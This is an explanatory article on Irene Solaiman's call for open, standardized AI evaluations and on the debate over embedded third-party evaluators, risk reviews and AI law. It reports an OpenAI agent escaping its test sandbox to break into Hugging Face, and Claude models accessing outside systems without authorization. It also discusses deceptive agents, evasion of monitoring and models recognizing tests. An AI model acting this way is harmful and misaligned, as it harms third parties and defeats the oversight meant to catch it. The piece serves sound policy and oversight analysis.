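# Irene Solaiman's call for open, standardized AI evaluations

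## What Solaiman said at TechCrunch Disrupt

Irene Solaiman is an American AI and public policy researcher and the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, a company that runs a leading platform for sharing AI models. In October 2026, she argued at TechCrunch Disrupt, a startup conference in San Francisco, that evaluators embedded in AI companies cannot replace government rules. She also questioned whether third-party reviewers are neutral, and called for open access to models and for reproducible, standardized evaluations.

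The conference ran from 13 to 15 October and was aimed at founders, growing companies and investors, according to *TechCrunch Disrupt 2026*, a listing by the venue, Moscone Center. Only a short summary of Solaiman's remarks is available. It includes little about her reasons and does not quote her or name the other speakers.

The phrase "built-in evaluators" more likely refers to people from an outside organization who work inside an AI company than to software that grades a model's answers automatically, because a proposal to embed such people was already in dispute when she spoke. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, pictures a few of them at any given time reading OpenAI's internal chat, sitting in its cafeteria, going through logs and asking to talk to executives. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, published in September 2026 by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group hostile to the AI safety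 field, criticizes growing pressure for a federal mandate to embed evaluators in frontier AI companies, the ones that train the most capable models. It also makes sense to ask whether people in that position could stand in for government rules, while hardly anyone would ask that about grading software.

### Solaiman and Hugging Face

Solaiman came to AI from international relations and human rights. She told the software company Siili's podcast that reading about so many human rights violations had been bad for her mental health, and she looked for another way to be useful. By 2019 she was a researcher and public policy manager at OpenAI.

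At the time, OpenAI was deciding how much of its new text-generating model, GPT-2, to release and how fast. Solaiman recommended releasing it in phases, which would leave time between them to test the model and build in safeguards. According to Innovators Under 35, a list of young innovators, she led this approach, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta later used it for ChatGPT, the new Bing search and LLaMA. The list also describes the trade-off behind it. A more open release lets more people audit a model, including bad actors, while a closed one limits the harm but may concentrate power.

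She also started OpenAI's research on bias and social impact, according to her FWD50 speaker biography, *Irene Solaiman (she/her)*, and her work on adapting GPT-3's behaviour earned a spotlight at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. She then spent nearly a year as AI policy manager at Zillow, the American property-listings company, according to a TechCrunch profile republished in Lifeboat Foundation's *Women In AI*. She joined Hugging Face as head of global policy in 2022 and became chief policy officer in 2025. She has also advised the IEEE, a professional association of electronics engineers that writes technical standards.

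Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot app for teenagers. Its three French founders published the model behind the chatbot, then turned the company into a platform for other people's models. Programmers often compare it to GitHub, the site where they share code. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, Hugging Face (2025) reported more than 7 million users and more than 2 million public models. The platform's core is the Hub, which stores models and datasets for anyone to download. The company description accompanying a conference talk in *Compression at the Edge* (Alexiuk, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists other services, including a way to query models without downloading them and paid security and support for businesses. Hugging Face benefits when developers publish their models, so it has a business interest in the openness its policy chief asks for. In August 2026 it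 agreed to a takeover by the chipmaker Nvidia.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and access to models

An evaluation is a planned test or investigation of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to people. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers give every model the same tasks and report a score, such as the percentage correct, so that readers can compare models.

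Much testing does not fit that form. In its comments to NIST, Hugging Face listed exploratory testing, safety-focused evaluations and studies of real-world impact alongside benchmarking. Someone who spends a week trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot is running an evaluation, and so is a researcher who tracks a hiring tool's effects on job applicants over a year. Neither has a fixed list of tasks or is likely to end with a single score.

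Even benchmark scores are less reliable than they seem. InfoQ (2026), reporting on a Hugging Face feature called Community Evals, noted that many traditional benchmarks are close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer be used to distinguish them. Reported scores also vary with the test setup, including the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, and the grader. A tester who counts the best of five attempts at each question will usually report a higher score for the same model than one who allows a single attempt.

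Community Evals is meant to address this by connecting a model's page to benchmark datasets, with a specification of how to run the test and a visible history of who submitted which score. Hugging Face also hosts a coalition called EvalEval, short for "evaluating evaluations", with the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. Its members complain that evaluations are flawed and that researchers have not agreed on how to document what an evaluation is good for. Solaiman's company had therefore been working for some time on the reproducible, standardized evaluations she called for at Disrupt.

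Who can run an evaluation depends on who has access to the model. A trained model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with enough computing power can download them, run the model on their own machines, examine its internal workings and keep an unchanged copy to retest later.

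The alternative is access through an API, or application programming interface. The user sends a request to the provider's servers and gets the model's output back, while the weights stay with the provider. The provider can change or withdraw the model, limit how much anyone uses it, and log requests. Solaiman worked on both GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI published, and GPT-3, which it offered through an API.

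"Open access" could therefore mean that developers should publish weights, or only that many more outsiders should be able to test models that stay closed. Her employer's business suggests the first reading, but her work on phased release suggests some caution about it. The summary of her remarks does not make clear which she meant.

### The July 2026 break-in

Three months before Disrupt, an OpenAI evaluation led to an intrusion into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026 and said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that a combination of OpenAI models drove the agent, and that OpenAI had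 made them less inclined to refuse hacking tasks for the evaluation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) had reported the disclosure by 21 July.

The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment without internet access, while OpenAI measured their hacking ability. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The agent ran code on dozens of servers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*. At the end of July, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the agent had reached four accounts, and that security researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Their assessment suggests that defenders had a chance of stopping the attack, but it does not excuse OpenAI's earlier failure to contain the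 models.

The break-in was awkward for policymakers because it happened during testing, behind closed doors, so safeguards on a public release would not have prevented it. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) drew that conclusion in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* a week before Disrupt, and called for legal measures to make the development process itself safe. They also linked badly designed experiments to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and cited a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. That figure does not show how many of the incidents did any damage.

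Others drew more modest conclusions. On 22 July the US congressman Jay Obernolte said the hack showed the need to properly fund the government's own team for assessing frontier models. Whitford (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* that a White House official agreed the team could use more resources but said hiring was difficult. The job of giving an account of the incident went to two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research.

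Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in September that existing laws on computer crime were probably enough to govern AI, according to Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*, an article for the conservative outlet Townhall. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that open-source AI had helped his team fight off the attack, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*. Solaiman's insistence on government rules is compatible with Delangue's position, because a law against hacking is also a government rule, and the summary of her remarks includes no requirement that the rules be new.

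By then, much of the debate had shifted to who should evaluate AI models. In September, OpenAI offered to let outside groups assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. Meanwhile, some third-party evaluators were under attack for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) described industry, policy experts and businesses struggling to decide whom to trust.

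Solaiman cannot have expected everyone in the audience to agree with her. Shortly before the conference, founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week cheered President Trump's call for the industry to police itself, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). But others in technology wanted more controls, including several hundred AI researchers and the president of Microsoft, Brad Smith, according to Hof's review of the week of Disrupt, *AI safety worries multiply but everyone's still racing full speed ahead* (2026). Outside the industry, California and dozens of countries wanted to make AI audits mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An audit checks something against stated criteria and reports a judgement, so a mandatory audit needs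 both an evaluator and a rule.

### Four separate claims

Solaiman's position is easier to assess in parts, since a person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others:

- Evaluators do not replace rules. This is a claim about what testing can accomplish without law behind it, and it could hold even if every evaluator were competent and honest. It also leaves room for evaluators. Someone who holds it may want them inside AI companies and want legislation as well.
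- Third-party reviewers may not be neutral. Solaiman raised this as a question about reviewers in general. It has several possible grounds, including who pays a reviewer, who grants the access and what the reviewer already believes about AI, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the rest.
- Access to models should be open. Here she was recommending something, so the case for it rests on a comparison of benefits and harms. How strong that case is depends heavily on whether she meant published weights or broader access to closed models.
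- Evaluations should be reproducible and standardized. These are two demands. A reproducible evaluation is one that somebody else can rerun and get the same result, within a stated margin of error. Standardized evaluations follow the same rules whoever runs them, which is what makes their results comparable. A laboratory could publish every detail of a test that nobody else uses, and its result would be reproducible without being standardized. Equally, several companies could agree on common rules for a test and keep the questions secret, and no outsider could then repeat it.

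## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

Evaluators had only just begun working inside AI companies when Solaiman said that this arrangement could not replace government rules. On 15 October, the last day of Disrupt, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and was one of the two groups that examined the July break-in. Six of its staff received workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

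EconoTimes also repeated Solaiman's remark, which TechCrunch had reported, that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. This supports reading "built-in evaluators" as people rather than software. Her employer, Hugging Face, also has a stake in the matter, since Anthropic named it as one of several more organizations with which it was in early discussions about evaluation.

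### How embedded evaluators differ from other testers

An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside a developer, with access close to that of its senior staff. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluator can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and releases it, and talk directly to employees. The evaluator can therefore assess the company itself, including whether it keeps its safety commitments, as well as the finished model.

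Pre-release testing usually gives an outsider much less access. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had API access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR signed off.

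The table compares the usual terms for five kinds of people who examine AI models. Individual contracts and laws vary.

| | Access | Who pays | Right to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Close to that of senior staff, on a continuing basis | Unsettled; in some cases the developer | Yes, though the developer may redact | None promised so far |
| Employee | Whatever the job requires | The developer | Only with permission, apart from protected whistleblowing | Only if management grants it |
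| Contractor for one pre-release test | One model, for days or weeks | Often the developer; some work unpaid | Depends on the contract; the developer often reviews the text | None |
| Outside researcher using the API | The model's outputs | The researcher or a funder | Yes, within the provider's terms of use | None |
| Government inspector | Whatever the law lets the inspector demand | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | As the law allows; much may stay confidential | Only if the law grants it |

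METR may publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, while EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, since Anthropic can have findings removed from a report without being able to block its publication.

The biggest difference between an embedded evaluator and a government inspector is authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The objection about authority seems right, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors. But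 Amodei gave the evaluators the narrower job of verifying and reporting, which they can do without the power to stop a release, provided the company lets them stay and publish.

### The calls of September 2026

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Their work would cover the training process as well as completed models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the other companies.

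Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft soon made calls of their own. Competitors have a practical reason to agree, because a company that slows down for safety wants to know that the others are slowing down too. Amodei called embedding the key step in making such commitments verifiable. By mid-October Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

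On 12 September, Altman promised that independent evaluators at OpenAI would get desks, badges and laptops, along with the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, the company formally offered to admit outside groups during training, rather than only before launch as it had previously. Constantin pointed out that this offer was vaguer than Altman's promise. OpenAI might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work, which it said it had done before. It was talking to METR and Redwood Research, among others, and listed its priorities as independence, scientific rigour, security and clear responsibilities.

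The offer included no date. It also didn't specify terms of access, so an outsider could not tell whether evaluators would read training logs and internal messages or only test unfinished models. The timing of their access was still a real change, because the July break-in had happened during testing.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would embed evaluators to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

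### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The same day, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, proposed such standards in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Other signatories run evaluation organizations that could gain from the extra work. The signatories want all frontier companies to embed evaluators, and they set five conditions for taking the results seriously.

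Their first condition is independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and should disclose and limit their conflicts of interest. A frontier company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. This condition guards against a familiar problem in financial auditing, where an auditor goes easy on a company to keep it as a customer.

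Accenture would have trouble meeting it, because the firm has other business with Anthropic to protect. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The fee alone would not disqualify Accenture, because the signatories object only to payments that depend on the findings. Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither existed yet, so it would pay Accenture directly. Critics have also objected to evaluators' personal and ideological ties to the companies.

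The signatories also ask each company to admit several organizations with expertise in different risks, because evaluators tend to miss risks outside their specialty. A company that admitted only experts on automated research could receive a good report even though nobody had looked at biological weapons. Anthropic partly meets this condition, since its evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks. The signatories also want companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Otherwise the public may see a single verdict and not learn that the experts disagreed.

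Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. They should also be able to speak to the company's board without management filtering what they say. Without these protections, a company could advertise a favourable review by someone who had seen very little, or keep an unfavourable one from its own directors. The letter allows temporary redactions to protect customers, privacy, security, public safety and "critical interests in intellectual property". That last exception could be broad at a company whose main asset is its knowledge of how to train models.

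Protection from retaliation is meant for evaluators who choose a reasonable method or reach an unflattering conclusion. It is intended to prevent self-censorship, which would be hard to detect because the criticism is never written. The signatories mention continued funding after bad news and protection against lawsuits. They do not say what should happen if a company ends the arrangement, which is the weakness Gyges had pointed out two days earlier.

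The remaining condition is that evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees. This includes the systems, data, tools and rooms that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, and private conversations with the people who know the answers. An exception protects data belonging to customers and other third parties. The condition stops the company from choosing which evidence evaluators see. In the Mythos 5.1 test, METR could question what Anthropic gave it but had little chance to look for anything else.

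The letter has no legal force. Its signatories want companies and evaluators to standardize, codify and enforce such conditions, and they offer as an example AEF-1, a standard that sets out terms for third-party evaluations. Shared terms mean that an evaluator does not have to negotiate independence and access from scratch at each company, and that a reader can check what the evaluator agreed to. The letter links to three early adopters: Transluce, an AI research lab, for an evaluation on mental health; SecureBio, in its published principles; and METR, for a report on four frontier developers. All three are evaluators, so the list does not show that any developer has bound itself to the standard for all its outside testing.

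In May 2026, METR published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined the AI agents these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March, and the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside the company's control. A pre-release test usually covers one model, but this study covered several companies over a period of time, including whatever models their staff were using.

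In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) described some of the evidence. It had set agents eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. It had also charted incidents by how deceptive the agent had been and how far it had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

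The signatories end the letter by saying that embedded evaluation should be "a complement to, rather than a replacement for" wider efforts at outside oversight. This overlaps only partly with Solaiman's position. The wider efforts in the letter would have companies tell the public more and give independent researchers broader access, which is close to her call for openness. The signatories want somebody to enforce their conditions, but they do not say it has to be a government.

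### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what an outsider can learn from a company's private evidence. In the report, Anthropic assessed the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. It focused on Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2".

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low as of July 2026, based on four claims. The models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The misalignment that Anthropic knew about would probably do little harm. It was very unlikely that the models had severe misalignment that Anthropic didn't know about and that affected their behaviour everywhere. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards had some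 chance of preventing it. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognize tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour during a test weaker evidence.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". It came out five days after Anthropic announced employee-like access, but METR had taken on the work earlier and did not have that access. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it. It made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but none in the conclusions.

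METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds, because a more capable successor could lack those limits.

METR agreed with Anthropic but was not very sure. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A reader who saw only the agreement would miss most of what the reviewers thought.

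Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without seeing them, outsiders can't tell how far to lower their opinion of the monitoring.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published on 5 November. It saw the private report and extensive other non-public data. The section covered the risks of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

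Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...", while the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate as a best estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two.

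The greater access came with heavier redaction. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be a good reason, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could add to the risk. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out, but they have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence shows.

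### What a public benchmark would miss

Saturation is a problem for evaluators' own tests as well as for public benchmarks. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these results, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. An evaluator inside the company can also look at what the model does in daily use, where the work can be harder than anything on a test.

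Evidence from inside a company can also expose mistakes in its reasoning that tests of the model would not reveal. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR found that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because better evidence had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

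Just preparing evidence for an outsider can turn up something the company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts its search had overlooked. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

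METR did not discover that incident, and Anthropic might have found it anyway. Still, a benchmark score would not have revealed it, because the failure was in how people set up the test and searched the records.

Benchmarks have a large advantage over such reviews because someone who doubts a published score can rerun the tasks, provided the tasks and the model are available. There is no equivalent way to check METR's view that a threshold was "plausibly" crossed. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what it meant. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they have not been able to see it.

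## Why evaluators might not replace government rules

The argument below is a reconstruction of why evaluators might not replace government rules. Only its last line comes from Solaiman:

1. An evaluation produces information about an AI system or the company that develops it.
2. Safety takes more than information. Developers need a duty to submit to evaluation, a threshold for unacceptable danger, and a consequence for crossing it, and all of this has to cover every developer.
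3. A voluntary evaluator cannot supply any of these things alone.
4. Evaluators therefore cannot replace government rules.

The argument is strongest as a claim about reliability. If it is right, voluntary evaluation cannot protect the public from a company that stops being careful, even though a careful company could build safe models without any law and a law could be ineffective.

Even without government rules, a bad report may worry customers, investors and insurers, and staff may behave differently when they know an outsider is reading the logs. How much this helps depends on how much the company cares about bad publicity, and it may care least when a rival is about to launch something better.

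### What a voluntary evaluator lacks

The investigation of the July break-in shows why a duty to submit to evaluation matters. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report on it but, according to Broadband Breakfast, didn't have access to all the relevant files. An investigator with a legal right to those files could have demanded them. In Britain, the law firm CMS notes, companies can release models with powerful agentic abilities without any required tests, provided they comply with other laws.

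Evaluators can recommend a threshold for unacceptable danger, but companies mostly choose their own. For example, METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic itself had written.

It is harder to show that a voluntary evaluator could never impose a consequence. The best counterexample to the third premise is a contract that lets an evaluator block a company's release and sue if the company breaks the contract. However, this power would come from the company, which could refuse to renew the contract, and the evaluator would need a court to enforce it.

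The biggest gap is that evaluators can't embed themselves in a company that doesn't invite them. MacCarthy and Beier compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone may suffer a permanent loss, so every company presses ahead. Discussing Anthropic's caution with its Mythos model, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) similarly argued that holding back a product works only if nobody else builds the same thing.

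Governments have a similar problem, because a law in one country does little to stop a developer in another from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. One government's binding rules can therefore narrow the gap in coverage but not close it.

### When a company wants to release a dangerous model

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds, two weeks before launch, that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company's managers think the evaluator has exaggerated the danger and want to release the model on schedule.

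Under a voluntary arrangement, the evaluator can argue with the company's managers and perhaps go to the board, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends. The evaluator may be able to publish a warning, but the most persuasive evidence would be details that nobody should publish, so the public would have to take the warning largely on trust. The company could release the model anyway and end the arrangement.

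Government officials might step in without a specific law. *Government control of AI has begun*, published in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, describes how the White House intervened over the release of Mythos without specific authority to block a model or concrete thresholds for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's request, but that would have worsened an already difficult relationship with the government.

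The government went further in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after launch. It cited national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), and Fortune described the measure as export controls. So the US government can sometimes stop a model even without an AI safety law, but neither the company nor the evaluator can know beforehand what would lead it to act.

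California was the first state to pass a law on the safety of frontier models, and New York and Illinois have followed. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out New York's terms, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law. The table compares these state laws with the EU's rules and the voluntary White House accord.

| | Timing | Main duties | Role of outside evaluators |
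|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar to the California and New York laws | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
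| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The code calls for independent evaluations, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Follow safety protocols; set up internal safety teams | Companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

#### California, New York and Illinois

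SB 53 would give the evaluator's warning some legal weight, but it would not necessarily stop the release. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and that California's Attorney General enforces it. The law's strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

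These companies must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might well pose such a risk. But the law requires companies to plan for these risks and does not forbid them from releasing a model that poses one.

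The outcome therefore depends on what the company promised. If its framework prohibits releasing such a model, doing so would break the law. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest ones. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill.

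The company could also change its framework first. According to PolicyRisk, it would have to publish any material change and a short justification within 30 days. The public would learn that the company had relaxed its policy, but possibly only after the model was released.

Even so, the evaluator would be better off than under a purely voluntary arrangement. The company could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it would be risky to announce that testing had found nothing serious. Large developers must also report their catastrophic-risk assessments to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law protects whistleblowers who report such dangers to regulators. But that protection is for the developer's employees and might not cover an evaluator from an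 outside organization.

New York's law would probably lead to a similar result. It also covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Its shorter deadline for reporting incidents would matter little here, because a dangerous test result is not yet an incident.

From 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, whereas working with a voluntary evaluator is optional. A developer that fell out with its auditor would have to find another. An annual audit might come months after a model's release, though, by which time the company could have launched several more.

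#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to supplying everything on the list. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its models, as well as testing them itself. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. It also agrees to give some outside evaluators free access after release so they can keep looking for problems. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the law still applies to it.

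In the biological weapons case, a signatory may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It writes the criteria itself, so its managers might still persuade themselves that the risk is acceptable. But the European Commission could demand documents, run its own evaluation, and then require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

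That is a much more serious consequence than California's, although the company could respond by launching only outside the EU. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also warns that the reporting duty has important limitations and, if interpreted narrowly, could leave incidents like the Hugging Face break-in unreported.

#### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is 308 words long. It calls on advanced AI labs to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). When that article appeared on 10 October, the administration had not yet explained how this would work.

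On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before they have agreed standards to audit against.

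Under the accord, an outside auditor could object to the release of the dangerous model, but the company would have no legal duty to heed the objection. It would have to consider the political consequences of breaking a promise to the president. Those could be a strong deterrent, but they depend on the administration's priorities, which can change much faster than a statute.

### Delangue's case for relying on existing law

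In Townhall, Bolt summarizes Clément Delangue's view as being that existing cyber laws are probably enough. The summary seems to draw on an interview with Politico. Delangue had explained his thinking more fully in a television interview on 2 August, and CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) shows that he wanted at least one new rule.

He said that cyberattacks must stay illegal and that companies must be accountable for their agents, or attacks would multiply. He also called for a rule requiring companies to disclose attacks by AI agents, including what engineers asked the agent to do and the steps it took, so that others could tell whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI made the mistake. For the July break-in, that record would have covered about 17,000 actions over four and a half days.

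The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* compares mandatory disclosure to laws that make companies report leaks of personal records. Delangue said that Hugging Face had to report the attack on its own systems. Requiring a report from the company whose agent carried out the attack would go further, because it could reveal failures that the victim had not noticed or could not explain.

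Delangue was less keen on giving the government control over models. The interviewer asked whether he wanted a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. He did not endorse it, and said that blocking releases was not a solution because the models in the break-in were unreleased. This is a good argument about the break-in, but it does not apply to a model that is dangerous because of what the public could do with it.

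He and Solaiman do not clearly disagree. Both could support a ban on hacking, a duty to disclose attacks and wider access to models. They would disagree if she wants the government to decide which models companies may release.

Existing law is also less certain than Delangue's September remark suggests. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who intentionally access computers without permission. It is unclear how the law applies when an agent breaks into another company's computers while trying to pass a test set by engineers. Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing laws might not give a clear answer.

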